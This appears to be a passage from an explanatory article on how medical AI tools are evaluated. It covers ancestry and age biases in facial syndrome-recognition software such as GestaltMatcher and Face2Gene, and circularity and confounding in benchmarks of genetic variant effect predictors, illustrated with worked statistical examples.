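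Lesmann and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that European clinicians had a similar problem, failing to recognise unusual features in the faces of African patients.

In a 2023 *Scientific Reports* paper, Echeverry, Martínez-Abadías and colleagues studied 79 controls and 51 Colombian patients who each had one of four syndromes. Many participants had mixed Indigenous American, African and European ancestry. The team measured the distances between 18 points on each face and also ran the patients' photographs through Face2Gene. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Diversity is a challenge for rare disease-detecting AI, study finds*, Face2Gene identified Down syndrome in 100% of both the Colombian patients and a European comparison sample. For Noonan syndrome, which affects the face, heart and growth, accuracy was 66.7% in the Colombian sample and 100% in the European one. Patients of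 mixed ancestry resembled the software's model of each syndrome least.

The study's 51 patients were spread over four syndromes, so the Noonan figure must come from a small group. Face2Gene also identified fewer than 10% of the Colombian patients with Morquio syndrome or neurofibromatosis type 1. The low rate for neurofibromatosis isn't surprising, since only 11.4% of the facial measurements differed between patients and controls, and the team found no significant overall effect on the face. Morquio syndrome had the strongest effect of the four, with 65.4% of measurements differing, so the software should have had plenty to detect. But without European results for Morquio syndrome, nobody can tell whether the software failed because of the patients' ancestry or because it identifies the syndrome poorly in everyone.

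### A larger test that mostly lacked ancestry data

In *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* (2024), Reiter, Pantel and colleagues used far more photographs, 4,473 of patients with 486 syndromes and 323 of unaffected people. They left out photographs from the tools' training data. D-Score, also part of Face2Gene, gives a single number for how strongly a face suggests any syndrome at all.

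DeepGestalt was more accurate, but GestaltMatcher covered more disorders. For syndromes with at least five photographs, DeepGestalt ranked the right one first 56% of the time on average and in its first 30 suggestions 88% of the time. GestaltMatcher's figures were 43% and 76%. Over the whole test, GestaltMatcher suggested 1,128 different syndromes and DeepGestalt suggested 340.

The data are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that ethnic background did not affect any of the three tools. About half of the photographs had no recorded ethnicity, and the analysis combined all 655 people who were not white into one group and compared them with 1,767 white people. The researchers compared the scores that the tools gave to each group rather than how often the tools were right. A tool could give African and European patients equally high scores and still name the wrong syndrome more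 often for the African patients. Even the scores differed significantly between white and other patients in the largest set of photographs.

### How different disorders can reverse a comparison

Lesmann and colleagues built the GestaltMatcher Database partly to study ancestry. By April 2024 it held 10,980 facial photographs of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. Many came from 2,224 scientific publications, and 138 clinicians contributed 2,312 unpublished ones. These contributions matter most for African patients, more than 40% of whom had not appeared in any journal.

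Of the patients, 16% had no recorded ancestry. Among the rest, 67% were European, 19% Asian, 7% African and 7% "Others", a group that includes Latin Americans. These groups are based on patients' reports of their own and their grandparents' origins, so they don't exactly match the DNA-based groups in gnomAD.

*GestaltMatcher Database* (2024) is still a preprint. A later version came out in October 2024, and Hustinx and colleagues, four of whom also worked on it, cited it as a preprint in August 2026.

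In a test on 882 photographs not used in its training, GestaltMatcher ranked the right disorder first for 62.07% of African, 53.54% of Asian and 55.45% of European photographs. The European photographs covered many more disorders than the African ones, including ultra-rare disorders that the software often gets wrong, so the gap doesn't by itself show that it works better for African patients.

An invented example with two syndromes, one easy to recognise and one subtle, shows how this can mislead.

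| | European patients | African patients |
|---|---|---|
| Easy syndrome | 90 of 100 right (90%) | 16 of 20 right (80%) |
| Subtle syndrome | 180 of 400 right (45%) | 3 of 10 right (30%) |
| Both together | 270 of 500 right (54%) | 19 of 30 right (63%) |

For each syndrome, the software is less accurate for African patients than for European patients. Its overall accuracy is still higher for African patients, because two-thirds of them have the syndrome that is easier to identify, compared with a fifth of the European patients. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If half of each group had each syndrome, accuracy would be 67.5% for European patients and 55% for African patients. Variant effect predictors can show a similar reversal, because ancestry groups differ in how common their variants are.

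Lesmann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the six disorders that appeared in both groups' test photographs. The correct disorder was now the first suggestion more often for the European group, by 16.96 percentage points, and was among the first ten more often by 11.17 points. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of photographs gives the underlying counts.

| | African photographs | European photographs |
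|---|---|---|
| Six shared disorders | 9 of 14 right (64%) | 26 of 32 right (81%) |
| All other disorders | 9 of 15 right (60%) | 264 of 491 right (54%) |
| All disorders | 18 of 29 right (62%) | 290 of 523 right (55%) |

The disorders found in both groups were easy for the software to identify, at least in European patients. They made up almost half of the photographs of African patients but only 6% of those of European patients. Every other disorder appeared in only one group, so the difference between 60% and 54% may have nothing to do with ancestry.

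Restricting the test to shared disorders does not make it completely fair. The African patients might have had more of the harder disorders among the six, or differed in age or photo quality. A better method would calculate accuracy separately for each disorder and give each disorder the same weight in both groups, but with 14 photographs across six disorders, the results would be very unstable.

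### How much can 14 photographs show?

If GestaltMatcher had been right for three more of the 14 African photographs, the African group would have led, with 86% against 81%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a share p of n photographs, the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is:

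[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies it to the figures from Lesmann and colleagues, who did not publish intervals for this comparison.

| | Right first suggestion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| African, all disorders | 18 of 29 (62%) | 44% to 77% |
| European, all disorders | 290 of 523 (55%) | 51% to 60% |
| African, six shared disorders | 9 of 14 (64%) | 39% to 84% |
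| European, six shared disorders | 26 of 32 (81%) | 65% to 91% |

For the gap on the shared disorders, a related method gives an interval from a 9-point African lead to a 44-point European lead, so the data are compatible with no gap or a very large one. On the 36 disorders shared by the Asian and European groups, Europeans led by 6.92 points. The interval runs from a 6-point Asian lead to a 20-point European lead, which is also compatible with no gap or a large one. These intervals treat every photograph as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if some patients contributed several photographs.

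To have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-percentage-point gap in accuracy between ancestry groups, a study would need about 100 photographs per group, all of patients with disorders found in both groups. To detect a 7-point gap, it would need about 770 per group. In 2024, the whole database had too few African patients for the larger study.

The test may also overstate the software's accuracy for African patients. A patient normally enters the database only after a doctor has suspected a genetic disorder and ordered a test that confirmed it. If doctors tend to miss a syndrome in African patients whose faces don't match the European textbook picture, those patients never reach the test set. The African patients in the test set would then be the ones who are easiest for software trained on European faces to recognize. This is the verification bias described earlier, except that doctors rather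 than the software filter the patients, and nobody has measured how large it is here.

### What more diverse training data changes

The stronger evidence from Lesmann and colleagues comes from an experiment in which they expanded a training set of about 3,139 photographs of European patients. They added about 1,568 more European photographs in one version and the same number of non-European photographs in the other. The mix of disorders stayed the same. They repeated this with five random samples and tested both versions on the same patients, so a difference in disorders can't explain a change within a group.

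| Ancestry group | Test photographs (average) | First suggestion right, European-only training | First suggestion right, diverse training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 445 | 56.2% | 52.4% | −3.8 |
| East Asian | 31 | 37.8% | 55.8% | +18.0 |
| Middle Eastern and West Asian | 30 | 36.1% | 46.8% | +10.7 |
| Latin American and Hispanic | 28 | 66.2% | 68.9% | +2.7 |
| Sub-Saharan African | 18 | 28.9% | 54.2% | +25.3 |
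| South-East Asian | 5 | 24.4% | 72.1% | +47.7 |
| Average of all 13 groups | 631 in total | 49.65% | 66.90% | +17.25 |

Hodan would probably belong to the Sub-Saharan group. Accuracy for that group almost doubled after the team added only about 119 photographs from it. The gain for South-East Asian patients looks even larger but is based on about five test photographs. Most of the non-European groups are tiny, but all 12 improved, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

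The 17-point average gives each group equal weight, so about four photographs of African American patients count as much as 445 of European patients. Weighting the groups by number of photographs gives a gain of about 16 points for non-European patients and about 2 points for the whole test set. The 17-point average is reasonable for judging whether the software serves every population, but it doesn't predict the improvement in a clinic where most patients are European.

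The gain for the first five suggestions was 13.29 points, not the 11.29 reported in the abstract. The abstract's figure matches the 69.95% given in the text for European-only training, but the detailed results give 67.95%, and averaging the 13 groups confirms that number.

Accuracy for European patients fell by 3.82 points for the first suggestion and 3.61 for the first five. The main text calls this fall marginal, but the abstract says that the improvement came without any decrease for European patients. Accuracy probably fell because the diverse version had a third fewer European photographs, since both versions had the same total number. Adding non-European photographs without removing any European ones might prevent the fall.

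A second experiment supports this. The team kept the training unchanged and gradually added non-European patients to the gallery, from none to all of those available. Accuracy rose for non-European patients and did not change for European patients. A hospital could therefore improve results for its own population by adding diagnosed local patients to the gallery, which is much easier than retraining a network.

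After diverse training, the Sub-Saharan group scored slightly higher than the European group. The experiment does not show that such training closes the gap, because the groups again had different disorders. Lesmann and colleagues say that performance for under-represented groups is still far below what more data could achieve.

### Age

Faces change with age, and most of the patients in the database were under ten when photographed. GestaltMatcher ranked the right disorder first for 52.8% of photographs of babies under one and 58.2% of photographs of patients aged ten or over. With only 53 photographs of babies, the interval for the lower figure runs from 40% to 66%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GestaltMatcher included the right disorder in its first five suggestions most often for children aged five to nine (83.5%) and least often for patients aged ten or over (71.5%).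 Almost half of the test photographs had no recorded age, and different disorders probably come to a doctor's attention at different ages, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the raw comparison by ancestry.

Age has a clearer effect on D-Score. Reiter and colleagues found that its scores rose with age, especially in unaffected people, and suggest that it may mistake normal signs of ageing for signs of a syndrome. According to *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome*, which used a later version, FDNA trained D-Score to work only on children. A comparison between ancestry groups would therefore be misleading if the patients in one group were older when photographed.

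### Who counts as unaffected?

GestaltMatcher and DeepGestalt cannot return "no syndrome". They produce a ranked list of syndromes for any face, so every suggestion for a healthy person is wrong. When Reiter and colleagues tested them on photographs of 323 healthy people, DeepGestalt put Angelman syndrome among its first 30 suggestions for 83% of them, and GestaltMatcher for 84%. Angelman syndrome causes developmental delay, very limited speech and seizures, which are also Hodan's main problems. Her doctor could easily mistake its presence on the list for support for the diagnosis.

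The tools' scores don't solve this problem. The team measured how well each tool's highest score separated patients from healthy people. GestaltMatcher had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and DeepGestalt had 0.73. D-Score, which FDNA designed for this purpose, reached 0.86.

The healthy people in this study matched one set of patients in age, sex and ethnicity, but only 44 of the 323 were recorded as not white. That is too few to measure false alarms separately for African, Asian and Latin American people. Reiter and colleagues also set no cut-off for D-Score. The later version treats a score above 0.75 as a sign of a syndrome, but their study can't show whether healthy African children exceed that score more often than healthy European children, which is possible even with D-Score's high AUC.

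Distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers is also easier than the task a clinic would face. Doctors are likely to photograph children who already have symptoms, and some of those without a genetic syndrome may still have unusual faces. A realistic test would include these children.

Some genetic studies use "control" to mean a person with a different disorder. *Molecular genotype-phenotype correlation in ACTB- and ACTG1-related non-muscle actinopathies* drew its control group from 1,499 photographs of patients with 321 disorders. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* compared 11 patients with a newly described recessive disorder to 90 patients with a related dominant one and 100 people with 100 different disorders. Such controls are suitable for testing whether patients with faults in the same gene look more alike than patients in general, but they can't show how often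 the software would wrongly flag a healthy child.

Ancestry can affect these studies too. If most patients with a new disorder come from one population and the comparison group is mostly European, the patients may look alike partly because of their shared ancestry. The *RNU4-2* study excluded comparisons between siblings, which removes the closest family resemblance but not resemblance due to shared ancestry.

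### Synthetic faces and newer matching methods

Much recent work focuses on making better use of the few photographs that exist. For *RDFace*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 456 photographs of children with 103 rare conditions, mostly through web searches of medical literature and hospital or patient-group sites. There were an average of 4.4 photographs per condition, and the best of six standard networks ranked the right condition first for 15.9% of test photographs, compared with about 1% for guessing.

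The team then generated synthetic faces as extra training data. One of its two methods, DreamBooth, adapts an image generator to each condition using the few real photographs available, then produces 100 new faces. The team ranked the synthetic faces by how closely the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth matched the average for real patients with the condition, and added the best matches to the training data. Diagnostic accuracy improved by up to 13.7% when real photographs were very scarce.

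The RDFace dataset, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, covers 46 countries and includes the overall distribution of country, sex and age, but not ancestry. It omits demographic details for individual photographs because the sources recorded them inconsistently. Other researchers therefore can't use the dataset as released to compare accuracy between ancestry groups.

Synthetic faces could make such a gap worse. If the four real photographs of a condition all show European children, the generator has no information about how the condition looks in a Somali child. Selecting the synthetic faces closest to the average would then add more faces like those in the four photographs. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) uses synthetic photographs to correct an imbalance between ten disorders, which had between 41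 and 312 real training photographs each. Correcting an imbalance between ancestry groups would require training on enough real patients from each group, and the underrepresented groups have too few.

Hustinx and colleagues instead changed how GestaltMatcher compares faces, without retraining the network. By May 2026 the database had grown to 15,381 photographs of 11,548 patients with 710 disorders. The standard method looks for the single closest photograph, which favours disorders with many photographs, since one of them may be close by chance. The new method averages all the photographs of the new patient. It then calculates a distance to each disorder:

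distance = 0.75 × (distance to the average of the disorder's known patients) + 0.25 × (distance to the closest photograph)

For disorders in the training data, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first rose from 38.5% to 48.8%. For disorders with six or fewer patients, which the network had not seen in training, it rose from 19.4% to 23.8%. These figures are lower than those in the 2024 study partly because they give every disorder equal weight, however few test patients it has. Equal weighting stops the common disorders from dominating the result, but it doesn't balance the ancestry groups.

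The main paper reports no results by ancestry, though it acknowledges that averaging can't fully correct a network that separates some ancestry groups poorly. The new formula could also raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy for African patients. If most known patients with a disorder are European, their average will be close to a typical European face with that disorder. For an African patient who closely resembles the one African patient in the gallery, the correct disorder could then rank lower than before, because the closest photograph now contributes only a quarter of the distance.

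The team could check this with data it already has, because the database records ancestry for most patients. Testing the method on patients outside the database would be harder. Hustinx and colleagues know of no other large, accessible database of this kind, and newer projects often reuse the same photographs. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for analysing and generating images of patients' faces, draws on the GestaltMatcher Database, RDFace and records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

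## How can a variant predictor be tested when the known answers helped to build it?

Developers of variant effect predictors have hundreds of thousands of labeled variants, far more than the 15,000 or so photographs in the GestaltMatcher Database. But many predictors were trained on ClinVar or HGMD, and tests often use variants from the same databases, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that nobody used to build the predictors, such as laboratory experiments and the health data of biobank volunteers. Tests on this evidence mostly rank the same predictors highest, but they give much less information about how often a predictor is right for a child like Hodan.

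### What predictors learn from

Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*, sorted 97 predictors of missense variants by what each could have learned in advance about human variants.

| Type | What it learns from | Examples | Number of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trained | Variants with pathogenic or benign labels, or the scores of another predictor that learned from such labels | REVEL, CADD, MetaRNN, VARITY | 53 |
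| Population-tuned | Variation in human populations, without clinical labels | AlphaMissense, popEVE | 6 |
| Population-free | Protein sequences from many species, sometimes with protein structure | EVE, the ESM models, CPT-1 | 38 |

REVEL's developers trained it to combine older predictors' scores, using disease-causing variants and rare variants they presumed neutral. CADD did not learn directly from clinical labels, but it counts as clinical-trained because one of its inputs, PolyPhen-2, did.

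EVE is trained without labels that mark variants as harmful or benign. For each human protein, it learns from related proteins in other species which sequences have persisted through evolution. A variant that fits poorly with those sequences gets a high score.

The ESM models extend this idea to all known protein families at once. Their developers hid amino acids in millions of protein sequences and trained a neural network to fill the gaps. A common way to score a missense variant is then:

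score = ln(probability of the usual amino acid / probability of the new one)

If the network gives the usual amino acid a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.003, the ratio is 200 and the score is 5.3. A score of 0 means that both amino acids fit equally well. But how well a sequence fits with evolution is only a stand-in for health. Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, reports that beyond a certain size, larger protein language models get worse at predicting the effects of variants. One possible reason is that they memorise parts of the evolutionary tree.

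AlphaMissense is harder to classify. Brandes describes it as a hybrid that includes supervised learning, while other researchers call it unsupervised. Its core learns from protein sequences and structures, without labels. Google DeepMind then fine-tuned it on how common variants are in humans and other primates, treating common variants as probably benign and unobserved ones as probably harmful. The developers also used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. "Population-tuned" is the most useful description here, because the training used allele frequency rather than laboratories' benign classifications, though allele frequency is often the reason for those classifications.

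### Two kinds of circularity

In 2015, Grimm and colleagues distinguished two ways a test can reuse what a predictor has already learned. In type 1 (variant-level) circularity, the same variants appear in the training and test data. In type 2 (gene-level) circularity, the test variants are new but come from the same genes as the training variants, and the predictor has learned which genes have mostly pathogenic variants on record.

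To prevent variant-level circularity, evaluators have to remove a predictor's training variants from the test set. Many predictors also take other predictors' scores as input, so evaluators have to remove the variants used to train those predictors too. Bulloni and colleagues found that 26% of the tools they reviewed use scores from predictors trained on labeled variants and released before 2015, and 18% use scores from newer ones. For example, *aiDIVA*, a 2026 diagnostic system, includes a model trained on about 156,000 ClinVar variants, and AlphaMissense and REVEL scores are among its most influential inputs. A test variant that is not among those 156,000 may still have been used to train REVEL.

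Allele frequency can also reveal the known answers. If a predictor uses it as an input and the test set includes variants that laboratories called benign because they were too common, the predictor can classify those variants correctly from frequency alone, without detecting anything about the protein. Its test results will then overstate how well it separates rare harmful variants from rare harmless ones, which is the task that matters in the clinic.

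Gene-level circularity can produce a high score even if a predictor ignores the variant completely. Suppose 90 of gene A's 100 known variants are pathogenic and 10 are benign, while gene B has 10 pathogenic variants and 90 benign ones. An invented predictor gives every variant in gene A a score of 0.9 and every variant in gene B a score of 0.1. An evaluator tests it on 200 new variants from the two genes, with the same mix of labels. The AUC compares every pathogenic variant with every benign one:

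| Pathogenic variant in | Benign variant in | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | Gene B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Pathogenic variant |
| Gene A | Gene A | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| Gene B | Gene B | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |
| Gene B | Gene A | 10 × 10 = 100 | Benign variant |

Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within either gene, the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Removing repeated variants would not reveal the problem, because every test variant was new.

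Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, tried almost the same thing on real data. They gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of the gene's previously labeled missense variants that were pathogenic. On variants classified later, this score reached an AUC of 0.74, about as good as the best conservation score they tested.

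Some of this imbalance is biological, since some genes tolerate changes much better than others. A gene's history is therefore reasonable evidence when a scientist compares variants across the whole genome. It is much less useful for Hodan, because the gene panel has already removed variants in genes with no known link to her symptoms. Her geneticist needs to know whether this particular change damages a gene that is already under suspicion.

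Most genes have too few labelled variants for the obvious solution, which is to test predictors within one gene at a time. *Evolutionary Curriculum Learning Improves Biological Sequence Modeling* (2026), which tests a new way of training EVE, reports an AUC of 1.000 for the tumour-suppressor gene *PTEN*. The test had 111 pathogenic variants and only two benign ones, so the perfect score means only that the two benign variants scored lowest. For the heart gene *SCN5A*, all 23 usable variants were pathogenic, so the AUC could not be calculated. *Understanding the heterogeneous performance of variant effect predictors across human protein-coding genes* concludes that there is currently no way to assess whether a predictor is likely to work for genes with few or no known pathogenic variants.

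### Mixing different parts of the genome

Newer AI models score variants across the whole genome, including the parts that do not code for proteins. In *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) evaluated leading models and found that the models' accuracy looks higher than it is because some genomic contexts have a much larger share of pathogenic variants than others.

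Po-Yu Lin (2025), in *學習全基因體定序分析與臨床應用*, a report in Chinese on his research year in Brandes's laboratory, explains the effect using the DNA language model Evo 2. Most known variants at splice sites, where the cell cuts and rejoins RNA, cause disease, while most in the 5′ untranslated region, a stretch of RNA before the protein-coding part, do not. Evo 2 marked nearly all the splice-site variants as suspicious and nearly all those in the untranslated region as probably harmless. Within each group, the scores of pathogenic and harmless variants overlapped heavily. When the researchers combined the groups, Evo 2 appeared to separate pathogenic from harmless variants much better.

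Lin calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox, and the arithmetic is the same as for genes A and B. If two groups are the same size, and a share p of one is pathogenic while the same share of the other is benign, a predictor that uses only the group has an AUC of:

p² + p(1 − p) = p

With p at 95%, a predictor that cannot tell two splice variants apart would still have an AUC of 0.95. This matters for tools such as *EVEE*, a 2026 classifier built on Evo 2, which has an overall AUC of 0.997 on 833,000 ClinVar variants of several types. *EVEE* may also be very good within each type, but the overall AUC doesn't measure this.

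Predictors can perform very differently when tested on a single kind of variant. *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* tested predictors on 36 pathogenic and 103 benign variants in the introns (the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out of its RNA) of genes linked to inherited retinal disease. SpliceAI, which predicts changes in splicing, had an AUC of 0.917. The general-purpose predictor CADD had an AUC of 0.657, and the genomic language model GPN-Star had 0.554, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value expected by chance. A laboratory that chose a predictor by its genome-wide score could choose one that barely separates pathogenic from benign variants of this kind.

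A similar problem affects missense variants. In ClinVar, about 40% of benign missense variants but only 3.6% of pathogenic ones are in disordered regions, the parts of a protein without a stable shape (Bulloni et al.). A predictor that used only this fact would have an AUC of about 0.68, but it would miss all of the roughly 1,550 pathogenic variants in ClinVar that are in disordered regions.

One solution is to match the harmless variants to the pathogenic ones. For *NCBoost v2*, a predictor for non-coding variants, researchers compared 765 pathogenic variants with 7,650 common variants from the same types of region. The AUC was 0.94, and results were consistent when they used rare variants instead of common ones. Lu and colleagues identify the best model for each type of variant, which is more useful to a laboratory than identifying the best model overall.

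### Laboratory experiments instead of clinical labels

Multiplexed assays of variant effect (MAVEs) replace the clinical label with a measurement. In one common design, deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of versions of a gene, each changing one amino acid in the protein, and put them into cells. They let the cells grow, or sort them by how well the protein works, and then sequence the DNA to see which versions have become rarer. In some experiments, yeast cells depend on a human enzyme to grow, so versions that produce a broken enzyme soon become rare.

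Livesey and Marsh tested variant predictors against assays of 36 human proteins, covering 207,460 amino acid changes. They removed every variant listed in ClinVar or gnomAD, and they left out a protein when testing a predictor trained on that protein's assay. Because they analysed each protein separately, a predictor could not do well just by giving high scores to variants in genes where variants are often harmful.

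The test compares two rankings of the same variants, one from the assay and one from the predictor. Spearman's correlation measures how well they match. If no variants tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's two ranks. Suppose an assay ranks five variants 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from most to least damaging, and a predictor ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones would give about 0.

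The correlation for the best predictor of each protein averaged 0.58, but it was almost 0.8 for some proteins and only about 0.3 for others. Livesey and Marsh then compared the predictors in pairs, using only the variants that both had scored. CPT-1, which combines EVE with an ESM model and structural information, won 92.8% of its comparisons, and AlphaMissense won 90.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. The highest-ranked clinical-trained predictor, VARITY_R, came ninth.

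A variant that damages a protein in a laboratory assay does not necessarily cause disease, so the researchers also tested 83 predictors on clinical data. In each of 819 proteins, they compared pathogenic ClinVar variants with mostly rare gnomAD variants that had no pathogenic classification. The correlation between win rates in the two tests was 0.978 for population-free predictors and 0.839 for clinical-trained predictors, most of which did relatively better on the clinical data. SNPred and MetaRNN ranked first and second on the clinical data but 13th and 18th on the assays.

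Livesey and Marsh attribute this gap mostly to circularity, since they had not removed any training variants from the clinical test. The gap could also arise if training on clinical labels gives a predictor information about disease that assays don't measure. They doubt this because VARITY, which was trained on clinical labels but carefully developed to limit bias from them, did no better on the clinical data than its assay results would suggest. This is a good argument, but it relies on a few predictors. Tests on newly classified variants provide a better check.

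The assays have weaknesses too. Two of the 13 newly added experiments measured only the amount of protein in the cell, so they could miss a variant that stops the protein from working without changing its amount. When several sets of results were available for a protein, Livesey and Marsh chose the one that agreed best with the predictors overall. This choice probably makes predictors in general look more accurate, although it doesn't obviously favour one over another. Developers can also adjust their models to do well on assays. The developers of ESM-1v, for example, chose it from several candidate models partly for its agreement with assay data.

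An assay tests a change whether or not anyone in gnomAD carries it, so a variant found only in Somali families is tested the same way as one found in Finland. But assays cover relatively few genes. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* drew on assays of 87 genes in MaveDB, a public database of such experiments, while Rastogi and colleagues counted 3,465 genes with a well-supported pathogenic variant. Hodan's gene may well have no assay. If it did, her laboratory could use the result directly as evidence about her variant.

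### Health traits in biobank participants

Some genes affect traits that biobanks measure in hundreds of thousands of people. Rare damaging variants in *LDLR*, for example, raise LDL cholesterol. A good predictor should therefore give higher scores to the *LDLR* variants of people with higher cholesterol. This test doesn't require anyone to have classified the variants first.

Tabet and colleagues compared 24 predictors in this way in *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* (2024). They used 140 gene-trait pairs, covering 99 genes, and DNA from about 470,000 UK Biobank participants. They included only missense variants with an allele frequency below 0.1%. For a measured trait such as cholesterol, they calculated the correlation between variants' scores and the trait. For a yes-or-no trait, such as taking a statin, they measured how well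 the scores identified the people who had it.

AlphaMissense was best, or statistically tied for best, in 132 of the 140 pairs. Over all the pairs, it did significantly better than every other predictor except VARITY. In All of Us, which had 245,400 participants and data for 116 of the pairs, AlphaMissense and REVEL were each best or tied for best in 110.

These counts treat ties as successes, so they make the predictors' results look more decisive than they are. For statin use and *LDLR*, AlphaMissense came first but was statistically indistinguishable from three other predictors. Ties are more likely when data are limited, which may help to explain why REVEL tied with AlphaMissense in the smaller cohort.

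The choice of gene-trait pairs could also have favoured some predictors. Tabet and colleagues took the pairs from earlier studies that had linked genes to traits, and some of those studies had used predictors to select the variants. Most of the top performers, including AlphaMissense, were not used in those studies, so this bias is unlikely to explain their success.

The larger problem is that cholesterol and body mass index, which appeared in 23 of the pairs, are very different from a severe childhood disorder. People with such disorders are also less likely to join a biobank as adults. A predictor could be good at ranking variants that raise cholesterol slightly but poor at recognising the variant that causes Hodan's seizures.

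Studies closer to rare disease don't always find the same predictor to be best. *Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants*, which used biobank data on single-gene metabolic conditions, found that ESM1b outperformed other predictors. Curtis (2025) compared GPN-MSA, a DNA language model, with 45 other predictors on rare coding variants in 18 pairs of a gene and a health trait. Curtis confirmed the developers' report that GPN-MSA was better than CADD, but found that it was not the best predictor for any of the genes. Developers can easily make a new predictor look strong by comparing it with a weak one.

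More than 90% of UK Biobank participants have European ancestry. The overall ranking of predictors was similar in All of Us, where more than half of participants identify as members of racial or ethnic minorities. This supports choosing the same predictor for a diverse population. It doesn't show that the best predictor is equally accurate for every ancestry group, because Tabet and colleagues ranked the predictors on the whole cohort rather than within each group.

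### Variants classified after the deadline

A predictor can also be tested on answers that are released only after it has made its predictions. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) runs challenges in which teams submit predictions before they can see the results. According to *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* (2024), the first five editions included 50 of these challenges.

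For the sixth edition, teams scored all possible single-letter missense variants by October 2021. Rastogi and colleagues then collected variants that ClinVar or HGMD had newly listed as pathogenic or benign by April 2023. They removed any variant at the same protein position as an older labeled one, which left 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants in 2,115 genes. Six teams had submitted 12 predictors, and the researchers added 48 others, none of which had been trained on clinical labels released after the deadline.

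ClinPred and MetaRNN, which both use allele frequency, had the highest AUC, at 0.92, compared with 0.88 for AlphaMissense and VARITY_R. Their lead came partly from benign variants that were still fairly common. The version of BayesDel that uses allele frequency did better overall than the version that doesn't, but worse on the rarest benign variants. ClinPred and MetaRNN also did worse on these variants but still outperformed most other predictors, so allele frequency doesn't explain all of their success.

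The deadline prevents most variant-level circularity but not gene-level circularity, because new variants are often in genes that were already in the training data. Rastogi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, which left only 2,140 variants in 504 genes. Many predictors that combine other tools' scores did worse in this test, but those not trained on clinical labels did not. This supports Livesey and Marsh's view that clinically trained predictors get part of their advantage from learning which genes tend to have pathogenic variants.

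Newer tools are often tested on variants classified after a cutoff date, but without balancing the pathogenic and benign variants within each gene. *AnnotateMissense* (Ascher, 2026) reports 88% accuracy on newly classified ClinVar variants for a model that uses allele frequency and older predictors' scores. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how well a gene-only predictor would have done on the same variants.

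The CAGI test compares predictions with classifications later made by laboratories or, for HGMD, reported in published papers, rather than with disease itself. All the predictors did worse on HGMD's pathogenic variants than on ClinVar's, probably in part because more of HGMD's labels are wrong. The laboratories may also have consulted some of the same predictors when classifying the variants. Rastogi and colleagues ask databases to record which evidence supported each classification, so that evaluators can exclude variants classified with the predictors' help.

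Testing only on the best-reviewed labels still leaves a predictor's accuracy uncertain. On the 47 variants with at least two ClinVar stars, nearly all predictors did better, and some had a perfect AUC. Similarly, *Enhancing missense variant classification in predicted intrinsically disordered regions* reports an AUC of 0.81 for one-star variants and 0.977 for two-star variants. One-star labels may contain more errors, which would make predictors look worse than they are, but variants on which several laboratories agree may also be easier to classify.

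Missing scores complicate the comparison further. EVE gave no score for 37% of the CAGI variants. Of the 26 predictors that Rastogi and colleagues examined in detail, 23 did better on the variants that all of them had scored, which suggests that the unscored variants were harder. Leaving out difficult variants can therefore improve a predictor's result. The study also did not report results by ancestry, and people of European ancestry are over-represented in ClinVar.

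### New mutations in patients and their healthy siblings

A predictor can be tested on de novo variants without knowing which individual variants are harmful. Healthy children have de novo variants too, so they show how many a group would have by chance. If a disorder is often due to de novo variants, patients should have more of the harmful ones. A good predictor should therefore flag many more variants in patients than in controls, who are often the patients' unaffected siblings. popEVE's developers tested it this way on children with severe developmental disorders.

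In this invented example, researchers sequence 1,000 patients, 1,000 unaffected siblings and their parents.

| De novo missense variants | Patients | Siblings | Excess in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Those that predictor A flags | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Those that predictor B flags | 400 | 230 | 170 |

About 200 of the patients' variants probably contribute to their disorders, although nobody knows which ones. Predictor A finds about 90% of these and predictor B about 85%. Each predictor's PPV in patients is roughly:

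(number in patients − number in siblings) / number in patients

This is 60% for predictor A and 43% for predictor B. The calculation requires equal numbers of patients and siblings, or rates per child if the numbers differ. It also assumes that both groups were sequenced the same way and that their parents were of similar ages, since older fathers pass on more new mutations.

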